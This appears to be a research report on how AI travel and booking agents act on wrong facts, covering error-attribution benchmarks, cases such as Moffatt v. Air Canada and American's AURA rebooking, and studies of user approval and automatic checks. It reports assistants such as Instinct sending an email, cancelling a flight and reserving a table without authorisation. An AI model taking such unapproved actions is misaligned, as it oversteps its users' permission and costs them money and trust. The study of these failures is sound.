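*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2026 on two collections of failure logs. Who&When has 184 logs of failures that arose naturally. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which step caused the failure. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also inserted errors into existing logs, in English and Chinese, and asked 14 models to find the earliest one.

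The table shows how often models named the exact step when they read the whole log and when they followed a more elaborate procedure.

| Logs | Origin of the errors | Reading the whole log | Best procedure tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHallu | The agents | Up to 41.1% | 42.7% |
| SearchAuditor | The agents | 28.8–38.3% | 36.1–44.9% |
| Who&When | The agents | 14.7–17.9% | 48.9–52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text logs | Planted | 68.3–71.7% | 76.3–80.3% |
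| Qiu and colleagues, English | Planted | 54.3–76.2% | – |

The tests differ too much in difficulty for the rise from 41% to 76% to be read as a year of progress. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, found 1.6% of the steps at fault in AgentHallu and 54.3% in the English logs of Qiu and colleagues. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tests. Likewise, across the two Who&When collections, the same three models scored about four times as high on planted errors as on natural ones. In Qiu and colleagues' Chinese logs, most models found only 50–60% of the planted errors.

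Better procedures have clearly improved this search. Deng and colleagues propose one in which the model first works out which earlier steps each step drew on. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where their content came from and what it affected, before deciding which step contains the first error. In one log, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared two lists at step 16, and gave a wrong count at step 19. The model followed the links between steps back to step 16, because the table from step 12 was correct. If an agent were booking a trip, the same tracing would lead from the hotel back to the choice of city.

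On Who&When, this procedure roughly tripled the share of exact answers with the same models. The gain nearly disappears if answers within three steps of the right one also count, with the new procedure scoring 69–72% and simply reading the whole log 61–73%. A near miss would be quite useful to a developer in a run of a hundred steps, but worthless in a four-step booking log, where any step is within three steps of the right one.

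Attribution has improved, mostly through better procedures, but models still miss about half of the steps at fault in natural failures. Many of these tests also make the task easier by telling the model that the run failed. When Shen and colleagues mixed in ten successful runs, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reported a mistake in eight of them. Some of these may have been real mistakes that the agent later repaired. Even so, a company that used such a model to check all its booking logs would spend much of its review time on trips that went well.

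A log may also lack the evidence needed to find the error. Liang and colleagues included only failures that a reader could identify from the log, and their models had no web access. The four-step Vancouver log might not have qualified, because nothing in it contradicts the wrong city.

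## Case reports from travellers and deployed assistants

When a real trip goes wrong, outsiders rarely see the assistant's log. They may have a screenshot, some emails, a complaint on social media and occasionally a court ruling. But unlike the experiments, these records can show how a mistake harmed a real person.

News reports often mix up three kinds of failure. An assistant may falsely believe that NeurIPS 2023 is in Vancouver rather than New Orleans, and book a hotel in the wrong city. It may have every fact right but act without permission, by paying for the New Orleans hotel before the traveller has agreed to it. Or it may misunderstand the request and reserve a room for someone who only asked the price. Only the first kind of failure can start the sort of error cascade described so far.

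The two problems also need different remedies. Looking up the conference city doesn't prevent an unauthorised payment, and asking for the traveller's approval is unlikely to catch a wrong city if the traveller also believes it is right.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-documented case comes from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family, and took a screenshot of the reply.

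According to the chatbot's reply, customers who "have already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the airline issuing the ticket. This was wrong. In the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Rivers wrote that the words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to a page of Air Canada's website that ruled out requests after the trip.

Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer twice, buying a one-way ticket to Toronto that day for $794.98 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) and a ticket back five days later for $845.38. They also phoned Air Canada on the first day, and an employee told them the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether Moffatt could claim it afterwards, so the call did not correct the chatbot's mistake.

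The mistake came to light only when Moffatt tried to get the money back. They first applied on 17 November and, after further correspondence, sent the screenshot on 5 February 2023. Three days later an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, when it was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers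 should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never submitted the relevant text.

Rivers decided that this was negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice if they had known they would have to pay the full fare. On 14 February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

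Small errors also carried through the damages calculation. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers put the total at $1,630.36 and, as a result, wrongly corrected Moffatt's accurate subtraction. He also made the reduced fare to Toronto $10 too high, because $380 plus $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax is $464.23, not $474.23. The two errors cost Moffatt $20. Anyone who checks only the final order will find nothing wrong, since its three parts do add up to $812.02.

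Moffatt's case is a clear example of a person acting on a false belief. The chatbot only answered a question, and Moffatt chose and paid for both flights. Asking Moffatt to confirm the purchase would not have helped, because Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and would have confirmed.

It is less clear whether the chatbot hallucinated. Belanger reported in *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline’s chatbot* that the airline appeared to have quietly dropped the chatbot afterwards. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply may have been prepared text that was out of date or had always been wrong. The case is good evidence of how a customer comes to act on a wrong answer, but weak evidence about language models.

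Chatbots can also recommend places that do not exist. *AI can plan your dream event* (Konsel-Taylor, 2026) cites a survey in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations reported this. A traveller who tries to buy a ticket to the invented place will probably notice in time, because nobody sells one. But a booking system will accept reservations for a hotel in the nearest town and a rental car, because both are real. Wrong visa advice is also likely to surface late, because airlines usually sell a ticket without seeing the passenger's visa and ask for it at the airport.

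### Seats given away because of a forecast

American Airlines' Automated ReAccommodation tool, AURA, acted on a wrong prediction by itself. The tool, in use since 2023, predicts which passengers will miss a connection and rebooks them beforehand. A wrong prediction can cause errors in later steps, just as a wrong city can, even though AURA is not a chat assistant and takes no instructions from passengers.

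The clearest account is View from the Wing's *American Airlines Gives Away Your Seat If They Think You’ll Be Late*, about a passenger who flew from Traverse City, Michigan, to Dallas via Chicago, apparently on 1 May 2025. Before the first flight left, American emailed the passenger about being "rebooked due to a delay", but there was no delay. The airline's app still showed the flight as on time, and it took off and landed on time. The passenger reached the gate in Chicago 20 minutes before boarding was due to begin and learned that the flight was full and their seat was gone.

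The new route went through Moline, Illinois, and was due in Dallas at 5:45 p.m. instead of 11 a.m. The original flight to Dallas left late, so the passenger would have had even more time to catch it. When they complained, American replied that it owed no compensation because a delay had caused the rebooking, though that delay never happened. Gary Leff, who runs the blog, thinks the passenger was entitled to compensation. American told him that it would contact the customer.

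The passenger could see the contradiction on their phone before takeoff, but the rebooking stood. A commenter on the blog checked a flight-tracking website and found that an estimated arrival delay of about an hour had appeared roughly an hour before departure, with no matching departure delay. If that is right, the original error was an estimate that soon proved wrong, but the decision based on it was not reversed. Wang and colleagues propose a record of dependent conclusions to solve this problem.

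In *American Airlines AI Gave Away Their Seats*, Leff (2026) inferred AURA's role from how the tool works. Leff quotes an internal American Airlines memo that describes the passengers whose seats AURA reuses as "certain to misconnect". The memo also warns staff that a flight may look slightly overbooked for a while as a result, and tells them to check a list of passengers expected to miss it. A gate agent who sees more passengers than seats therefore already has an explanation, which probably makes a wrong prediction harder to spot.

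The article describes passengers in Miami who missed a wedding because a gate agent told them their flight to Boston was closed while other people were still boarding. Leff considers AURA the most likely explanation, but this depends on his guess that the passengers had just come off a delayed connecting flight. The gate agent may have made a mistake, so this case is too uncertain to count as a software error.

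In August 2026 the tool moved two better-known passengers, the Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen and the media consultant Beverly Hallberg. Accounts of what happened next conflict. *American Airlines Rebooks Passengers via AI System Without Asking Them*, which relays a report from View from the Wing, says both reached their gate in Chicago on time and were turned away. Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, writes that nobody was turned away at a gate, that Thiessen kept flying, and that Hallberg got her seat back by phone. Hallberg had described phoning the airline to restore her booking during a long wait on the tarmac, which fits Elliott's version better, at least in her case.

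The error was again the claim that a connection would be missed, when it might not be because the connecting flights were delayed too. If Elliott is right, Hallberg lost only some time on the phone. She noticed early enough to undo the change, unlike the passenger from Traverse City.

American Airlines has another tool, Connect Assist, that deals with the same problem more cautiously. *Technology is making travel even easier this summer* (American Airlines, 2025) describes software, tested in Dallas and Charlotte, that identifies passengers who might miss a connection and looks for a chance to hold the departing flight briefly. The airline later said that its staff use the tool to make sure a hold would not disrupt the rest of the schedule. If the software is wrong about a passenger, a plane may wait a few minutes unnecessarily, but nobody loses a seat.

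A reader of Elliott's column suggested a similar improvement to AURA. The airline would reserve a place on the later flight but keep the passenger's original seat until boarding closes. The passenger from Traverse City could then have boarded as planned despite the wrong prediction. But American could not promise the original seat to someone else hours earlier, which is much of the tool's purpose.

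### What Instinct did without being asked

Instinct is an assistant that people text as they would a friend. Skift reported in September 2026 that it can book and rebook trips from a text thread. Its maker, Spear Street Technology, is a startup led by Noah Shinn, a former research scientist at Sierra, which developed τ-bench.

The best-attested complaint does not involve travel. Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote publicly that Instinct "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that she noticed by the next day and disconnected her email account. The email contained no known factual errors and apparently did no damage beyond her loss of trust. The assistant acted without authorisation, which checking the email's facts would not have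 prevented.

Two more expensive stories come from Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), which links both to posts on X. They are best treated as allegations.

In one case, a user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. The user found out too late to decide. Instinct may have misunderstood the request and taken an action when the user wanted only information. It may also have understood the request but been wrong about what the next click would do. Direct Message News also describes the cancellation as happening while Instinct was trying to display the terms, and some websites show the terms only after the customer has clicked on "cancel". In that case the error would be a false belief, although a very brief one with no later steps to affect.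 The log would show which explanation is right.

In the other story, a man in Los Angeles had to pay $200 after Instinct reserved a restaurant table he had not authorised. The article calls this a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in its text. Someone who pays a no-show fee may not have known about the table until the charge appeared, whereas someone who pays a cancellation fee has usually found the reservation and tried to cancel it. This was an unauthorised action if the man never asked for a table, but a misunderstood request if he had asked which restaurants were free that evening.

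No wrong city, date or price spread from one step to the next in these accounts, so they are not evidence of error cascades. They do show why cascades could become more harmful. When an assistant acts before the user has agreed, the user loses a chance to notice a wrong fact before the assistant acts on it.

### If the assistant had held the card

The table compares five of the cases. Its last column asks whether the company's booking system could have stopped the mistake.

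| Case | Kind of failure | Would a payment card in the assistant's hands have made it worse? | Could the booking system have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt's two tickets | False belief | Probably | No, both tickets were valid |
| The seat in Chicago | False belief | No, the airline controlled the seat | Yes, by checking the flight's status again |
| Instinct's flight cancellation | Misunderstood request or false belief | No, access to the booking was enough | Only by asking for confirmation |
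| Instinct's restaurant table | Unauthorised action or misunderstood request | Instinct could already connect to users' cards | Only by asking for confirmation |
| Instinct's email | Unauthorised action | No | No booking was involved |

Moffatt would have paid the same fares if an assistant had made the bookings, but might have lost the chance to discover the error before buying the second ticket. Moffatt bought the two tickets five days apart. If they had applied for the first refund in that time, they might have learned the real rule and looked for a cheaper way home, though in fact they applied the day after the second purchase. An assistant with a payment card might have bought both tickets at once. It might also have told Moffatt only that a refund was available, without linking to the page that contradicted it, and Moffatt would then have had no screenshot to show the tribunal.

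The companies that handle the payments have not settled on an approach. On the day OpenAI's agents began paying through ChatGPT Wallet, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the bank was blocking agents from shopping with cards its customers had given them.

A block like JPMorgan's might have saved the man in Los Angeles his $200, if the restaurant required a card for the reservation. It would not have stopped the flight cancellation, the email or the loss of the seat in Chicago, because none of these required a purchase. Controlling the card is useful, but an agent can still do a good deal of harm with access to an existing booking.

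Direct Message News also reports that Resy, a restaurant reservation service, temporarily suspended one user's account after Instinct flooded the service with reservation attempts. Booking systems detect unusual behaviour like this more easily than factual errors, because a single reservation for the wrong evening looks like any other.

### Why nobody can count these cases

The cases show that people and software act on wrong facts, and some of the ways the mistakes go uncorrected. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, mainly because only some mistakes become public and nobody publishes the number of trips that went well.

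Publicity depends a lot on the person affected. Elliott points out that AURA had been moving passengers for three summers before the complaints of August 2026, and says the change was in who noticed. Thiessen has a newspaper column, and the Miami story reached hundreds of thousands of people through a Reuters correspondent. Instinct was open only to invited users, so its early users were hardly typical travellers either. A sudden series of reports can therefore mean that a tool has got worse, that more people use it, or that it has inconvenienced somebody with a large audience.

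Other mistakes go unnoticed. A passenger who accepts AURA's new flight may not find out that they would have made the original connection. Air Canada's chatbot may have given the same wrong answer to other grieving customers, and some of them presumably gave up after the first refusal.

American says its technology has cut the average delay to a customer's final destination by 25% since 2023, according to Elliott, and Leff had the impression that wrong rebookings became less common over the year before May 2026. Both may be true even if AURA still rebooks some people who could have caught their original connection. For example, if AURA moved 100,000 passengers in a year and was right about 99% of them, the average delay could fall considerably, but 1,000 people would still lose a seat they could have used. American could estimate the actual number of wrong rebookings by comparing the time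 each rebooked passenger's first flight arrived with the time the original connection closed its doors.

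## Studies of whether users catch the error before approving it

American's AURA moves passengers without asking them first, but ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve each purchase. The user is then the last check, and if the agent has the wrong city, the booking goes through unless the user notices. The participants who caught false facts in the ExploreLLM study were testing a prototype and had no purchase to approve, so their results are weak evidence of how well this check works. Larger experiments provide better evidence.

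### Plan-Then-Execute

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant: two currency trades, a credit card payment, a TV repair appointment, some alarms, a return flight between London and Amsterdam, and a week in Japan with hotels. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, and the banks, airlines and hotels were simulated.

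For each task, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into a tool call. The researchers separately varied whether users were involved in planning and in execution, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants involved in planning could edit, add, delete or split steps. Those involved in execution saw each tool call before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. Participants not involved in a stage had to accept what the assistant produced.

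Three of the six initial plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. In the group with no involvement, they trusted on average 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the flawed ones, so their answers barely indicated which plans were flawed.

He and colleagues called a participant's trust *calibrated* if they trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 50%, the same as if someone had trusted every plan. Letting people edit the plans did not change the average. The researchers suspect that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

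These figures make the participants look more careless than they were, because some of the flaws were technicalities. The currency plan put both trades under one step, although the assistant could make only one tool call per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but anyone reading the plan as ordinary English would have thought it covered both trades. Trusting the flawed credit card plan was also often the better choice, because it led to a correct result in 78% of cases when nobody intervened, while the correct plan for Japan did so in only 6%.

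The participants' judgements of the finished tasks are stronger evidence. When nobody intervened in the currency task, the assistant always bought the euros but never made the second trade. Even so, 52% of the participants in that group trusted the result.

The next table shows how often each group ended up with a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
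| Currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

For the trip to Japan, the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and that error carried into the hotel booking. Some people who saw each tool call and could stop it corrected the trip, but more than three quarters of them still ended up with the wrong one.

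Involving users could also do harm. Participants who edited the alarm plan, which was already correct, made it significantly worse. The differences between the four averages are small enough to be due to chance.

Even with a high-quality plan, 235 of 717 tasks ended with a wrong result, and in nearly half of these the assistant had put a wrong argument into a tool call. A user who approves the plan "book a hotel near the conference," for example, has not yet seen which city the assistant will enter.

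The participants had little at stake. They earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and they weren't spending their own money or booking their own holiday. Someone booking their own trip has more reason to look closely, though the study can't show how many more errors they would catch.

### Checks that could not have found the error

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants may have missed errors because they didn't check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did before accepting an agent's work, and most did check something.

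The study's 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a silent error. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

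In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests. But in 23 of these, the extra checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

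A traveller can make the same mistake with a trip to Vancouver by checking only that the hotel dates match the flight dates. They can match even if the conference is in another city. Checking the conference website could reveal that error.

In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the error, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds for bookings, one successful hotel search after a failed flight search could be enough to make the traveller less careful again.

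Programming skill helped users fix the silent errors, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, although both groups were small. Someone who regularly attends NeurIPS would presumably be more likely to question Vancouver as the location than someone who often books travel through assistants.

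The 39% figure varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, and reading code is unlike reading an itinerary, so it should not be taken as the rate at which travellers miss or catch wrong cities. It also improved from 28% to 51% after participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Travellers rarely get this kind of feedback until they are on the trip.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, came closer to real bookings in a preliminary study of eight people using commercial agents. One task was to plan a trip with hotels, flights, taxis and restaurants. In two hotel-booking trials, participants missed an error, though a debatable one, because the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In a clearer error, the agent's list of actions recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so a user who read only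 the list could reasonably have approved the wrong date.

It is hard to follow an agent's written plan and its screen at the same time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. However, eight participants described switching between the plan and the live page, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

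### What an approval screen leaves out

The approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet shows the items, the total and the card. Constantin reports that each approval, for instance by fingerprint, creates a record of what the user allowed. The payment network then issues a token that stands in for the card, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real number. This protects well against stolen card details and purchases nobody approved, but a fingerprint only establishes who approved the hotel, not whether it is in the right city.

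Suppose an agent wrongly writes that NeurIPS 2023 is in Vancouver and, several steps later, asks the traveller to approve six nights there for $1,080. The items, total and card on the screen are accurate, because they match the purchase the agent is about to make. The traveller can compare the price with their budget and confirm that they want a hotel for the conference, but the screen doesn't show the earlier sentence that led the agent to choose Vancouver. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new problem with approving agents' actions: the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it.

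A more useful screen would also state the facts behind the purchase. The table compares three versions of this screen for an invented hotel price of $180 a night.

| Line on the screen | Everything correct | Wrong city | Wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Six nights in New Orleans, 10–16 December | Six nights in Vancouver, 10–16 December | Six nights in New Orleans, 28 November–4 December |
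| Total | $1,080 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| Event and year | NeurIPS 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 | NeurIPS 2022 |
| Venue | Ernest N. Morial Convention Center | Vancouver Convention Centre | Ernest N. Morial Convention Center |
| Source | NeurIPS page for the 2023 meeting | None found | NeurIPS page for the 2022 meeting |

The total is the same in all three cases. The line with the event and year reveals that the year is wrong, and the missing source is a reason to doubt Vancouver. If the dates came from ServiceNow's page, the source line would at least show that they did not come from the organisers.

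The assistant's software should fill in these lines from the pages the agent opened and from the booking itself. If the language model writes them, it can invent a source, just as it can invent a city, or write 4 July when it has selected 9 July. Showing the last day for free cancellation would also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone. A traveller could then focus on the bookings that are hard to reverse.

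This screen is a proposal, and none of these experiments tested one like it. There is some reason to doubt it would help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites earlier research in which few people paid attention to or understood the permissions they granted when installing an app. A traveller who approves a booking by fingerprint without reading the screen would not benefit from a few more lines of text.

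### The cost of asking too often

People soon tire of an assistant that asks about every fact as it comes up. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026) retells an extreme case from Business Insider. A co-founder of the AI startup Plato asked one of OpenAI's Dots to organise an office move and gave it access to his email. Each time it asked him questions, he told it to manage by itself.

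Over a few days the Dot sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers. It reported every small change and asked about obvious things. When somebody suggested meeting at 9:00, it sent a separate email to ask whether they meant Pacific time. The movers complained that they couldn't keep up with the questions, and they still hadn't reached an agreement after several days. The founder looked for new movers without the Dot's help.

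This is one person's story, and it involves no factual error. Asking about Pacific time was silly for a local office move but would be sensible for a call between London and New Orleans. The agent could not tell which details were worth asking about, and after its user refused to answer its questions, it asked everybody else.

The best figures on users' attention come from programming. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review of an agent's actions the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic notes, and a careful reader would approve those too, so the figure doesn't mean that users leave 97% of prompts unread.

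A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the software blog Hyrax, which discusses Anthropic's data, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was replacing manual approval and so had an interest in showing that it works badly. But the decline over a session fits *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

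*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action went through on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Since these are all reports of failures, they can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

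Whether a question is worth asking depends on four things: the chance q that the fact is wrong, the loss L if the mistake goes through, the chance d that the user notices it when asked, and the cost c of asking. The question pays off if

d × q × L > c

Suppose the assistant gets the city wrong 5% of the time, a wrong city costs $1,500, and a user asked to confirm the city would notice the error in 40% of cases. Asking then saves $30 on average, which is well worth a minute of the traveller's time. For a restaurant reservation with a $20 fee, the same chances give an average saving of 40 cents. The formula also leaves out that each trivial question may make the user less likely to notice an error the next time an important question comes up.

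Zhou and colleagues developed a fuller model that counts only time. It chooses when the agent should stop and ask, based on the chance that each step is right and the time needed to confirm a result, find an error and redo the work. They tested it with 48 people on simulated shopping, photo editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints.

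Nearly all of the time saved came from early errors. Checkpoints cut the total time by about 29% when the error was near the start and by 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error was near the end. For a conference trip, this favours asking the user one question as soon as the agent has settled the city and dates. However, the model relies on the assumption that users recognise a wrong step when they look at it, and the study measured time rather than missed errors.

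Hyrax's figures offer some support for asking users to approve the plan instead of each action. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, so they were evidently not approving them out of habit, though some may have changed their minds about what they wanted. The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, who had not chosen their tasks, were much less critical.

Fortune reported in June 2026 that Visa expects customers at first to have to approve most agent purchases through a notification. For later, when agents buy without asking, OpenAI is considering limits on spending, categories or time periods. A limit of $1,500 for hotels in December would stop an extravagant booking but not the hotel in Vancouver.

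### What travellers say about letting AI book

Surveys can reach far more people than these experiments and cover respondents' own holidays, but they measure what people remember and what they think they would do. Most surveys on AI and travel come from companies that sell travel or travel software. Greetwell (2026), a travel seller, commissioned one and published its method and questions in some detail. Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026) summarises three others.

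| Sponsor | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greetwell | 1,000 US leisure travellers | AI choosing and booking a flight without the traveller double-checking | 68% have little or no trust |
| Booking.com | Over 37,000 people | AI making decisions independently | 12% are comfortable with it |
| Mews, a hotel software company | 3,250 travellers | AI planning the route | 44% are comfortable with it |
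| IATA, the airlines' trade association | Over 10,000 travellers in about 200 countries | Use of AI for planning travel | 49% have used it |

In another survey, from autumn 2025, just over one in five customers and contacts of a travel protection company said they would consider an AI agent for their next international trip (Parkinson, 2026, *Travellers Are Still Largely Distrustful of AI Trip Planning*).

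None of these questions covers payment alone. Someone may be happy for an assistant to pay for a hotel they picked, but not want it to choose the hotel. Small differences in wording also matter a great deal. Deep Arrival's *Travel AI Trust Surveys Point to a Verification Gap* (2026) compares a survey in which 24% trusted AI travel recommendations with an American one in which 65% trusted AI recommendations "at least to some degree".

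Greetwell's respondents seem to want to double-check, which is sensible, but the experiments suggest many would check badly and feel confident afterwards. Only 11% of respondents had used AI both to plan a trip and to book something, so few had much practice with bookings.

The survey also asked the 485 people who had used or tried AI for travel about bad recommendations. Of these, 16% said it had recommended a place, tour or activity that didn't exist, 27% said it had given them wrong prices, opening hours or other details, and 10% said it had sent them to a business that had closed for good. In all, 55% reported at least one problem, which included places that were merely fully booked.

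The 16% is a share of people, not of recommendations. Someone who got one invented museum among a hundred suggestions counts the same as someone whose only suggestion was invented. Many probably found out before leaving home, so the figure doesn't mean that one in six travelled to a place that didn't exist. Respondents could also report only the mistakes they had noticed. A traveller who was given the wrong price for a real museum may have paid at the door without remembering the earlier figure.

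## Tests of automatic checks and of undoing a booking

Users often approve a booking without noticing a wrong fact, so developers also build checks that don't depend on the user's attention. Software can look up facts, track the agent's uncertainty, monitor its work between steps, correct its tool calls, and delay or reverse the payment.

### Looking the fact up

The simplest safeguard is a program that checks each airport against a list of all three-letter airport codes. It will reject "Kolkata Bhawanipur" before the agent searches for a flight, but it will accept Minneapolis (MSP) in place of New Orleans (MSY) because both codes are real. A slightly better program also looks up the city for each code and compares it with the city in the plan. This catches the Minneapolis error, but if the plan itself wrongly names Vancouver, a ticket to Vancouver (YVR) will pass the check.

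The table applies four lookups to mistakes from the earlier examples.

| Mistake | List of airport codes | Code compared with the planned city | Flight timetable | Organiser's page for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airport at Bhawanipur | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| MSP instead of MSY | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| EK6 leaving from Gatwick | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
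| NeurIPS 2023 in Vancouver | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| NeurIPS 2023 starting on 28 November | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The agent can check the conference only against the organiser's page for the right year. A search can easily return last year's page instead, because it has the same conference name and much the same text, and other websites have had a year to link to it, which tends to raise its rank. The new page may be only a few weeks old. Adding "2023" to the search helps, but a page about the 2022 meeting may mention plans for 2023, and an article from early 2023 may describe the 2022 meeting. The agent therefore has to check which year's meeting a page describes, and can't rely on the publication date for this.

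Nor can developers rely on the model to notice, since models often adopted outdated answers in the web-search experiment by Yang and colleagues.

A program can do better by opening the organiser's page for the named year directly and checking that the year appears in the heading. It can also check the weekdays. For example, 28 November was a Monday in 2022 and a Tuesday in 2023, so a schedule for "Monday 28 November" cannot belong to the 2023 meeting. ServiceNow's page, with the right year in its heading but the previous year's days below, shows that checking the heading alone isn't enough. If a page gives no weekdays, the program can find the mistake only by comparing the dates with the organiser's own.

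An agent that finds the right page can still misread it. If a conference meets in several cities, as NeurIPS does in 2026, the agent also has to ask which city the traveller means.

### Carrying doubt forward

An agent may guess a fact instead of looking it up. To help detect this, a program can calculate an uncertainty score for each step from the probabilities that the language model assigns to each piece of text it writes. Other methods ask the model how confident it is. But a score for the latest step can be misleading, because an agent that earlier guessed the city was Vancouver may get a low uncertainty score when it picks the hotel closest to the Vancouver convention centre.

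Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, therefore combined the scores of all the steps. If Uᵢ is the uncertainty at step i, Wᵢ is the weight of that step and N is the number of steps, the uncertainty of the whole run is

U = √( (1/N) × Σ (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)² )

Squaring makes one serious doubt count for more than several slight ones. A step gets more weight if it strays from the user's question or if the agent's action doesn't fit what the tool returned. The researchers set the weights by training a small statistical model on hand-labelled runs.

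In an invented example, an agent books a trip in four steps: it determines the city, picks a flight, picks a hotel and pays. Here, 0 means no doubt.

| | Scores of the four steps | Last step only | Plain average | Formula, equal weights | Formula, city weighted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent unsure of the city | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Agent sure of Vancouver | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

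The formula reveals a doubt that doesn't show in the last step. But if the agent never doubted Vancouver, there is almost no doubt to carry forward.

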